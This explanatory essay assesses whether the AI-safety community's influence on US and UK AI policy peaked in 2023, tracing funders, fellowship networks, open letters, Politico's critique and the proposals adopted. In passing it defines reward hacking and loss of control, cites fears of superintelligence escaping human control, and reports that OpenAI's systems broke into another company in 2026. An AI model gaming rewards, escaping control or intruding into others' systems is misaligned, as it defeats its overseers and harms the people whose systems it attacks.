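# Did the AI-safety community's influence on policy in Washington and London peak in 2023?

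## Who are the AI-safety community, and what counts as influence?

The AI-safety community is a loose network of researchers, funders, think tanks and campaigners whose main concern is that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe or human extinction. In 2023 the White House and Downing Street took up several of its concerns. Over the next two years both governments turned towards growth, competition with China and lighter rules. Then in 2026 AI incidents, public hostility to AI and an American election made AI safety a leading political issue again. So the common claim that the community's influence peaked in 2023 needs retesting, and the result depends a good deal on who belongs to the community and what counts as influence.

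### What its members fear

Misuse means using an AI model to do great harm. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has warned that advanced AI could help people create bioweapons, according to The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*. Loss of control means that an AI system acts on aims its makers did not intend, and they cannot stop it. Josh Engels, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind in August 2026, worries most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds smarter AI without people. He argues in The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?* that nobody knows how to make systems safe enough for that.

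The most extreme concern is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace this concern to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom reasoned that a superintelligence, an AI more capable than people in every domain, could turn out extremely well or extremely badly, so steering it has to come first. Yudkowsky expects any superintelligence built with current methods to escape control and wipe humanity out.

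A minister can't do much with an argument that abstract. The research paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned the philosophy into engineering problems, such as reward hacking (a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted) and scalable oversight (how people can supervise systems whose work they struggle to check). That probably made the fears easier to raise with a government department, because officials know how to commission tests and monitoring.

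### Who belongs to it

The research groups include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which became known for its mathematical approaches to safe AI. A central funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Think tanks and fellowship programmes, some of them funded by Coefficient Giving, give officials access to specialists. Campaign groups lobby more openly. The Center for AI Policy in Washington, by its own account in *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, pressed for laws that would meaningfully reduce existential risk. The community also includes worried staff inside the AI companies, not all of them in safety jobs. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 set off a national argument, had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a company first builds a model's abilities.

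Many of these people arrived through effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe the result as one "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions hold it together. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) separates effective altruists, who mostly provide money, from "safetyists", who do research and campaign. But it lists Yudkowsky, a researcher, with the effective altruists, so the distinction is hard to maintain. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, doubts that a precise definition is possible, because people belong by sharing concerns and there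 is no formal membership.

They also disagree about what to do. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, wants an immediate, indefinite and international moratorium on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. He told The Indian Express, for *The AI safety debate*, that regulation isn't enough. Others want testing, transparency and outside inspectors while development continues. Katja Grace (2026) complains in *Live disagreements with people around me* that the "sophisticated and worldly" position in her circle is to worry about over-regulation, when she thinks too little regulation would do far more harm. She also says people around her are afraid to involve the public, which they see as uncontrollable. A law that requires testing would therefore be a success for some of the community but would disappoint those who, like Krueger, want a moratorium.

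### Neighbours and rivals

Researchers on bias and present harms, usually under the name "AI ethics", study problems such as discriminatory hiring software, facial recognition, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Many of them see talk of extinction as a distraction that draws money, talent and attention away from people AI already hurts. Some engineers reply that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model.

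The two fields have little contact with each other. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to classify 3,555 papers, and put 95.4% under "disengagement" and only 32 papers under "radical confrontation". The "disengagement" category includes papers that simply never mention the other field, so much of it may be ordinary specialisation.

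The narrow definition of AI safety works better for judging political influence, because a law against biased hiring software, even a good one, is not evidence that people worried about extinction got their way. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider a broad conception that would remove the divide by counting any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They find it in tension with how safety researchers and organisations themselves talk.

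Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible and think safety regulation does more harm than good. Texas Public Radio distinguishes the movement's enthusiasts from a "tech right" that adds the nationalist argument that regulation would let China win. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, until recently Trump's adviser on AI, are its best-known figures.

Populist opponents of the AI companies are easier to mistake for the community, because they sometimes ask for the same things. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, joined Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon at a conference in Washington and called for an immediate pause on AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Krueger could have supported both demands. But the populists' complaints are mostly about jobs, children and the power of large corporations. Gage (2026) writes in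 *The AI factions*, a guide for political organisers, that they object to who controls AI rather than to the technology. She also points out that a widely used tracker of campaign money labels both groups' election funds "pro-safety", which inflates estimates of the community's strength based on it. Some campaigners want the two groups to form an alliance. The community has historically feared that everyday worries would push extinction risk out of any bill, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, while others now see those worries as a way to win support.

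Some AI companies also talk about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023 and told the Senate he favoured regulation. By mid-2025 his support had softened, but in September 2026, after OpenAI's systems broke into another company, he called for a slower pace. Critics suspect that large firms want rules which smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The Center for AI Policy makes the opposite criticism, saying that in the fight over SB 1047, a Californian safety bill, the companies' interests did not match what they said about safety.

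Anthropic is hard to classify. Amodei left OpenAI to start it in 2021 and has presented it as the firm that puts safety first. But it also sells AI models, and in September 2026 it was heading for a stock-market listing that could break records, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Gage records that the company gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for binding rules on frontier AI. Anthropic also has close personal ties to the safety community. Holden Karnofsky, who founded Coefficient Giving, works at Anthropic and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister.

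The community's apparent influence depends heavily on whether Anthropic counts as part of it. If it does, the community includes a chief executive who can speak to a prime minister over a weekend. If it doesn't, the safety policy scene in Washington in mid-2026 was "only a handful of advocacy organisations", as Leicht puts it in *The Flood*. It is sensible to classify people and groups by their main concern. The community then includes Anthropic researchers who are mainly worried about catastrophe and campaign groups that exist to prevent it, whoever funds them, but not Anthropic itself. When a government adopts a measure that Anthropic wanted partly for commercial reasons, the community's share of the credit is doubtful.

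### Who makes the decisions

In Washington, the president sets direction through orders and appointments, federal agencies carry it out, and only Congress can pass a federal statute. The community's career guide, *The US AI policy landscape*, rates the Executive Office of the President as an especially good place to work because it can set the agenda. The government's AI testing body is part of the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute (US AISI), became CAISI, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

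Power in London is more concentrated, because a prime minister with a majority in Parliament can usually turn policy into law. Until July 2026 a technology department was responsible for AI policy. When Andy Burnham became prime minister, he abolished it and moved its work into a new business department, as ITPro reported in *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now sits in cabinet. Under the plan in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British testing body, went to the Cabinet Office, where a new taskforce and a prime ministerial adviser on AI would support Burnham. Anyone who wants to change British AI policy therefore now has to reach the centre of government.

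### Five measures of influence

Political salience is how much attention politicians and voters give an issue, whatever they then do about it. Policy influence is a change in what a government does that would not have happened without the group in question. People often treat the first as proof of the second. It helps to look at five things separately:

- Attention: how much politicians, voters and the press discuss catastrophic risk from AI.
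- Access: meetings with decision-makers, advisers whom they listen to, and people from the community who take government jobs.
- Official framing, or how a government defines the problem. A speech about losing control of AI frames it one way and a speech about beating China another.
- Institutions and budgets: bodies that test for these dangers, and the staff and money they have.
- Binding law: duties that a company can't decline, such as reporting requirements above a compute threshold (an amount of computation used in training a model).

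A campaign can attract publicity without gaining access to policymakers or changing what happens. The 2023 open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for six months gathered more than 30,000 signatures and a great deal of press, but Frazier concluded a year later that it had done nothing to slow the technology. Humans First, a populist campaign group, had plenty of publicity in the summer of 2026, but a source familiar with the administration told Axios for *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) that nobody in the group had any access to the White House.

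The measures of influence diverge more widely in Burnham's announcement of 30 November 2026. He told MPs that AI was approaching the point of improving itself without human direction and that people must always keep control, which is almost the community's own framing. He also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. The Budget had added £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Yet he only asked AI developers to be transparent, and the cyber security bill he promised to pass puts duties on essential services, data centres and IT providers. Britain had barely moved on binding law for frontier developers. It had moved a long way on four other measures, though the access that week went to company heads and government experts.

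More attention can even cost a group influence. Leicht, in *The Devil You Know*, argues that the tech right had room for manoeuvre in Washington by avoiding the most salient issues, and that it loses that room as ordinary politics spills into AI policy. The same logic ought to apply to safety experts and their donors, who also do well where few others are watching. But obscurity isn't ideal either. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) lists five conditions that help an expert community to shape policy:

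- the issue is uncertain and salient;
- the experts have access to decision-makers;
- the field has respected data, and the experts' aims fit existing institutions;
- policy is still at an early or technical stage;
- the experts are credible and more united than their competitors.

Salience helps with the first of these and tends to bring the early, technical stage to an end.

### Who gets the credit

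In *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, Dür (2008) adopts a definition of influence as a causal relation between what an actor wants and what happens. So a group that got what it wanted did not necessarily have influence. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) uses a survey of interest-group leaders in eight European polities to investigate whether some groups may get their way while hardly lobbying at all.

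One of the guardrails that Burnham proposed in November 2026 was that independent experts should be able to check whether AI developers are managing their risks. If Parliament made this a legal duty, the community could claim a win, since its career guide already lists safety evaluations among the policy levers worth working on. But Amodei and Altman had both promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and both wanted common safety standards. UK AISI, a government body with security responsibilities, had briefed the prime minister on the growing risks and would be an obvious candidate to do the checking. AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham in July, and one commentator quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* credited his change of mind to the institute's letter and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions,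 which Burnham said AI tools had enabled.

Dür describes three ways to work out who influenced a decision. One is to compare the outcome with what each group wanted, which is useless here because all of them wanted roughly the same thing. Another is to ask the people involved, but campaigners may exaggerate their role to please supporters or play it down to avoid provoking opponents, and officials like to say that nobody influenced them. The third is process-tracing, which means following the decision step by step through documents, meetings and drafts. It handles rival explanations best, but much lobbying happens in private, and a lack of evidence for one step may only mean that nobody kept a record.

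If members of the AI-safety community helped create UK AISI in 2023, then some of what looks like independent advice from officials in 2026 is a delayed effect of the community's influence. Dür's point about opposing lobbies also applies here, since a group can lose and still have made a difference if the outcome would otherwise have been worse.

The best evidence that the community changed a policy would be a rule containing something it wanted and the companies opposed. The next best would be dated drafts showing that its proposal was inside government before companies or security officials took it up, or evidence that an adviser from the community wrote the crucial passage, with no sign that anyone else would have. The claim would be much weaker if security officials already had the plan ready or a company supplied the text.

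Comparing countries helps a little. By mid-September 2026 Trump had seen OpenAI's systems break into another company and had heard Amodei and Altman call for a slower pace, and he answered that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. So rogue AI systems and worried chief executives don't produce a response like Burnham's by themselves. But the difference between the two leaders' responses need not be due to the community. Burnham spoke more than two months later, days after an attack on one of his own departments, and Trump had not had to deal with an attack like that. The two leaders also have different politics, and Burnham had a testing institute with about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, according to figures in the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

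## How did the community reach policymakers by 2023?

The community had prepared for years before its seemingly sudden arrival in government in 2023. Academics in Oxford had worked on extinction risk since 2005, and an American foundation had paid for AI policy experts in Washington since 2019. So when ChatGPT turned AI into an urgent subject for politicians, the community already had researchers, written proposals and a few people in junior government posts. The community was also lucky that a famous scientist and several company heads raised the same alarm that spring.

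### Oxford, Cambridge and the 2021 AI strategy

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005. It began as a three-year project and at first worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, dates its turn towards AI to around 2010, when one chapter of a book Bostrom was writing on existential risk grew beyond what he had planned. The chapter became *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. Cambridge gained a related institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, in 2012, and FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became the centre's first executive director.

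The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) moved closer to government after 2017, when Allan Dafoe joined to start a programme on AI governance, the rules and institutions around AI, which grew into FHI's largest team. Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Over the years, Parliament invited eight FHI researchers to present their work, and several junior researchers went on secondment to government to advise on technology policy.

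Oxford's philosophy faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, much of the 2018 grant went unspent, and the institute closed in April 2024. But its governance team had already left in 2021 to become an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg worked at FHI and admits that his account isn't unbiased, so his claims about its impact are less reliable than the grants and dates.

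Covid made catastrophic risk much easier to explain to ministers. In June 2021 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther 2021), a list of things the government should do about extreme risks in the next twelve months. Toby Ord was an FHI philosopher, but Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther knew their readers from working in government, Mercer as an adviser in a cabinet minister's office and Dannreuther as a consultant in the Cabinet Office. Three specialists from the Cambridge centre, FHI's governance team and OpenAI contributed the AI chapter.

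Ord and colleagues put prices on many of their proposals. Tracking progress in AI research would cost £600,000 a year. A scheme to place AI experts in Parliament and the civil service, modelled on an American fellowship called TechCongress, would cost £1.5 million a year. They also wanted £35 million a year of free computing power for safety research and other socially useful work, and a commitment to keep AI out of nuclear command systems. They pointed out that these sums were tiny compared with the cost of the pandemic, which had exceeded £300 billion in 2020 alone. They suggested that the government include their ideas in its forthcoming AI strategy.

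The UK government published that strategy, the *National AI Strategy*, in September 2021. In it, ministers said they took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and a non-aligned one would pursue aims that people don't share. The Office for AI, a government unit, was to coordinate an assessment of long-term risks, which would look at technical expertise in government and the value of research infrastructure. The government also promised to monitor AI progress more precisely. That month Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted Ord's book on existential risk at the United Nations.

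Some influence from *Future Proof* seems likely, since monitoring, expertise and research infrastructure appear in both documents, three months apart. But an official worried about falling behind on technology could have wanted all three without thinking about extinction, and it would take drafts or a participant's testimony to show who supplied the sentence on AGI. The government also conceded little by including that sentence. The passage turned immediately to deepfakes and attacks on infrastructure, and the chapter around it promised a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. The community had gained some access and one paragraph of official framing, but no budget or law.

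### Money and people in Washington

The American effort had much more money. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years for Georgetown University to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank on technology and national security. The foundation's money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna.

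Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* argues that if AI kept advancing quickly, demands for government action would become more frequent, and much would depend on how well officials had been advised. The foundation thought that security officials cared too much about technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents and could worsen an arms race. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run the American intelligence community's research agency. His founding team included a former CIA analyst, a former chief judge of a military appeals court, and Helen Toner from Open Philanthropy. Pentagon officials would take such people seriously, and the foundation had checked Matheny's reputation with defence and intelligence leaders before funding the center.

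In 2019 the foundation also worried about too much regulation. One risk it listed for the grant was that CSET might draw attention to AI and so prompt premature rules. Four years later, people from the same network were asking Congress to license AI developers.

Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August, and CSET put its total funding at over $100 million. By then Matheny had joined the Biden White House, where he oversaw policy on technology and national security. After he went on to lead the RAND Corporation, one of Washington's oldest and best-connected think tanks, Open Philanthropy gave it $26 million in about six months. The first grant, in April 2023, was $5.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion. He used it for a technology policy training programme and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging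 Technology Fellowships and Research*. RAND received another $10 million for biosecurity research in May and $10.5 million in October. Part of the October grant paid for a new centre on China, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*.

The fellowships cost far less. In January 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for a first group of fifteen technology policy fellows, about $190,000 each including the cost of running the programme. Five went to Congress or federal agencies, including the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, the Pentagon's policy office and the national cybersecurity agency. The other ten went to think tanks and advocacy groups. The programme then became a separate non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Its fellows, most with backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, receive training and then a placement of one or two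 years, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a nonprofit help lawmakers understand A.I*.

By the autumn of 2023, Horizon fellows were well placed in Washington. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, also found current or former fellows in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and on two congressional committees important to AI. The fellow in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office had come directly from OpenAI.

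### Why such a network works

The community began by paying for expertise before anyone in government wanted it. CSET's founders had almost four years before ChatGPT to hire analysts and meet officials. Open Philanthropy could fund them even though the subject might never become important, because it accepts that many of its grants will fail if a few succeed greatly. A company or a government department would struggle to justify the same spending.

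Next, the funder helps experts get jobs close to decisions. Congressional offices have few staff who understand technology, and a 1970 law lets a non-profit pay the salary of a fellow who works there, so a senator gets a specialist for free. Open Philanthropy said the work included drafting legislation and educating members of Congress. Fellows also know which outside experts to call. If many of those experts share a funder, a senator can hear similar advice from several people and mistake it for independent agreement, although I know of no count of how often that happened.

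The last stage is to have an explanation ready when something happens. Officials with a week to form a view will generally use an existing plan. On 19 April 2023, five weeks after the release of GPT-4, the RAND scientist Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He also asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND later said this was because the proposal wasn't final. That September Alstott testified to a Senate panel on existential risks. Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony he had heard from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

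### What the FTX collapse cost

The community nearly lost much of this before it became useful. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was effective altruism's most famous donor. His FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with plans to give away at least $100 million that year, and it had committed more than $130 million by the summer. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Organisations that had already received money faced possible claims from FTX's creditors. Bankman-Fried had also been one of the largest donors to Democratic candidates, so the movement lost a route into politics as well as research funding.

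The reputational damage lasted longer. After Sam Bankman-Fried's arrest on fraud charges in December 2022, people who had grown up in the movement began to distance themselves from it. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, gives the example of Daniel Colson, who had once helped run a project to start effective altruist groups at every college. By 2023 he led a think tank on catastrophic AI risk and was playing down the connection. Journalists could also introduce effective altruism to readers as the movement of a disgraced crypto founder, as Bordelon did.

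Yet it is hard to find a meeting or a policy that the community lost in Washington because of the FTX scandal. Its access grew faster over the next twelve months than ever before. The main reason is probably that CSET, RAND and Horizon depended on funding from Moskovitz and Tuna, whose fortune had nothing to do with FTX. Matsakis reports that Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harms from future AI models by October 2023. But the community now relied even more heavily on one couple, which made it easier to portray as a billionaire's network.

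### The spring of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy, and the more capable GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Ministers and senators could try the technology for themselves and learn more from it than from a briefing paper.

On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that Open Philanthropy partly funded, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for six months the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused, and proposed specialised regulators, outside audits, tracking of large computing clusters and legal liability for harm. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, as well as Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

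Neither government tried to impose a pause. A week after the letter, Britain published the white paper promised in its 2021 strategy, which left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law for the time being. On 4 May Vice-President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic and told them they were responsible for the safety of their products. By the autumn officials were seriously discussing two of the letter's lesser demands, outside testing and the monitoring of large training runs, although the letter was only one of several places where they could have met those ideas.

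Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google became public on 1 May. He had worked for half a century on the neural networks behind modern AI and had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. He said he wanted to be free to talk about the dangers. This mattered because he hadn't come up through the AI-safety community. A sceptical official could dismiss Bostrom as a philosopher, or a Horizon fellow as someone with a funder, but neither objection worked against Hinton. His warning was also noticed well outside AI policy. *Brave (in a) new world*, an article about chatbots that give medical advice, cites it as a sign that even developers expected massive disruption.

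On 16 May Sam Altman appeared before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley. He asked for a new agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. He also wanted safety standards and independent audits. Many senators were delighted, because they were used to technology executives who resisted regulation.

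By the autumn Blumenthal and Hawley had put licensing into a framework for legislation. The idea could have reached them through Alstott's paper, the former OpenAI employee serving as a fellow on Blumenthal's staff, or Altman's public remarks. The timing is slight evidence for the community's influence, since Alstott's proposal was circulating in Congress at least four weeks before Altman spoke. But OpenAI wanted licensing too, so the framework isn't evidence that the community got something the companies opposed. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether the fellow was working on the framework, only that the senator made his own decisions.

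The second open letter came on 30 May from the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaign group in San Francisco that had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy late in 2022. It was a single sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers, engineers and executives signed, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

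The one-sentence May statement contained no policy, which is surely why the heads of competing companies could sign it. Signing it committed a laboratory to nothing, whereas signing the March letter would have meant stopping work. The statement was a step back for campaigners who wanted a moratorium, but it made it possible for politicians to talk about extinction without sounding foolish.

Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister, used that permission the next day, when he said the government was looking very carefully at the risk. A week later he announced the summit that Britain would hold at Bletchley Park. The White House moved more slowly, securing voluntary promises from companies in July and issuing an executive order in October. By then, existential risk had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament, which the essay *Big bang, low bar* calls "surprising tables"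 for the subject.

ChatGPT and Hinton would have drawn politicians' attention to AI without any grants, but the network probably changed what politicians heard next. An official who asked in May 2023 what could be done about dangerous AI was likely to meet people who had been working on testing, licensing and computing power for years. Officials who asked about discrimination or copyright could also find experts, but few of those experts had colleagues working in Senate offices.

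### Politico's investigation and the replies

The network itself became a political subject on 13 October 2023, two and a half weeks before the executive order, when the news site Politico published an article about it by Bordelon. He described a web of fellows, think tanks and grants that was pushing Washington to focus on catastrophe, and wrote that researchers close to effective altruism now largely dominated Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI.

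Some of his critics objected to the arrangement regardless of what the fellows believed. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funder has a policy interest, and shouldn't draft laws that might profit the funder's associates. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. Both had the AI companies in mind. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, who led the foundation's AI policy grants, sat on Anthropic's board.

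Others objected to the message. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, called the focus on speculative harms "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said that people were placing allies around Washington and that "it's all kind of hidden". He compared the effort to the network that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had built. Both critics thought licensing would protect the leading companies from competition.

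Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that the foundation had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows, and that it also funded people who didn't share its concerns about catastrophe. He argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, not smaller firms. Moskovitz promised that any profit from his Anthropic shares would go to philanthropy. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said that his organisation didn't screen applicants for their beliefs or direct them to particular offices. He would have preferred government to have its own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists couldn't overpower it. RAND and CSET both said that their funders had no control over their conclusions.

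The claim about screening is only half convincing. Bordelon found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 saying that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks. But the document also said that ideological diversity was valued and no particular worldview was expected, and one of the first fellows went to the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group. The programme seems to have attracted people who shared the foundation's concerns without requiring them to, which would be enough to tilt the advice Congress received.

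The financial accusation looks weaker. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had publicly opposed licensing in June because it "looks like picking winners", which would be odd if the network existed to win licences for Anthropic. But Stretton's point doesn't depend on anybody's motives. A congressional office ought to know who pays its staff and what that funder has invested in.

Bordelon showed much more clearly where people worked than what they changed. The fellow in Senator Todd Young's office worked mainly on biotechnology. The one at the Senate Commerce Committee had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law to subsidise semiconductors. Heinrich's office said that senior aides supervised its fellow. Offices have good reason to play down a fellow's role, but Bordelon didn't identify any clause in a bill that existed because a Horizon fellow wrote it.

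The network kept growing while he was writing about it. A week later, Matsakis described several new think tanks. Colson's group had already met two dozen lawmakers, and the Center for AI Safety had just registered its first federal lobbyist. In Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, more than half a dozen sceptical researchers complained that the money was distorting how policymakers discussed AI, and one called it "overwhelmingly lopsided". Civil rights groups held their own briefing in Congress that September, which Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji still thought they were at a disadvantage, because the effective altruists were better organised and agreed with one another.

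### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Raji worried more that legislators would spend their limited attention on hypothetical disasters and neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. *Nature* made a similar complaint in 2023, asking people to stop talking about doomsday when AI was already causing harm. Jeffrey Hiday, RAND's spokesman, answered that analysts could and should discuss both. Venkatasubramanian didn't think Congress could. He said it tends to consider a technology once and then lose interest, and asked, "if you only have one shot, what do you do?"

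*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the objection into premises, which are that talk of existential risk has certain effects, such as more hype and investment in AI or a bigger public role for technology executives, and that these effects draw effort away from present harms. For each effect, one can ask whether it happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it displaced anything. Investment did rise, for example, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and the investment may have caused the fear. The paper concedes that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from present harms.

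There is good experimental evidence on how news about AI affects the public's views. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. One group read five news items about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how much they would matter.

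The headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't reliably make people care less about present harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. In the second, one result favoured the critics. Similar headlines lowered ratings of the impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten, which fell just short of significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. When they tried again with 4,800 new participants, the effect disappeared. In every group, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

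This is strong evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make people forget everyday harms. It is much less relevant to Raji's complaint, because a survey respondent can rate both kinds of danger as serious, whereas a Senate committee that spends an afternoon on bioweapons can't spend it on anything else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction: the experiments don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention, and Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

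A proper test would compare hearings, agency staff and research budgets before and after spring 2023, and look for work on present harms that stopped or shrank. Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October is weak evidence against the objection, because it covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights as well as the most powerful models. Raji and Venkatasubramanian could reasonably answer that those sections might have been stronger if their side had been as well represented in the discussions.

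## How far did Washington follow its proposals in 2023?

Washington adopted the community's proposals for finding out what AI companies were doing, but not those that would have let officials stop them. By early 2024, a company planning a model larger than any yet built had to tell the Commerce Department, and a new federal institute was preparing to test models. But no official could refuse permission to train or release a model, and Congress had passed no law on frontier safety.

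### What the community asked for

The community never agreed on a single list of proposals. The open letter of March 2023 contained the boldest demand, a pause, while Jeff Alstott of RAND wrote one of the most detailed plans for federal officials. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September, Alstott (2023) wanted the government to oversee companies as they gather thousands of advanced chips, run a training computation that costs millions of dollars, and release the resulting model. Once a company puts the whole model online, nobody can take it back.

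Under Alstott's plan, companies would report any computing cluster with more than about 10,000 advanced chips and check the identity of customers who ran very large computations on it. Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to protect it from theft. Independent assessors would examine such a model before and during training and again before release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches, and the developer might have to fix an unsafe model before going ahead. Alstott also asked for a safe harbour for companies to share safety problems. He wanted two controls on synthetic DNA as well, because he feared that AI would eventually let a lone attacker cause a pandemic.

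The table sets the community's main requests of 2023 against what happened to them.

| Proposal | Who else wanted it | Outcome | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Elon Musk and some well-known AI researchers | No government imposed one | No |
| Licences for frontier models | OpenAI, Microsoft, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley | A Senate framework that never became law | No |
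| Reporting above a compute threshold | Microsoft wanted checks on customers of large data centres | A duty in the executive order of October 2023 | Yes, until January 2025 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | The leading AI companies; civil rights groups wanted tests for bias | Companies promised to test, and the order made them share results | Only the sharing of results |
| A government testing body | OpenAI wanted a new agency, and other companies supported the institute once it existed | The US AISI, founded in November 2023 | No power to compel |
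| Legal liability for developers | Consumer groups, Blumenthal and Hawley | No federal statute | No |

### The promises of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House. *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a summary by the law firm Jones Day, describes them as non-binding.

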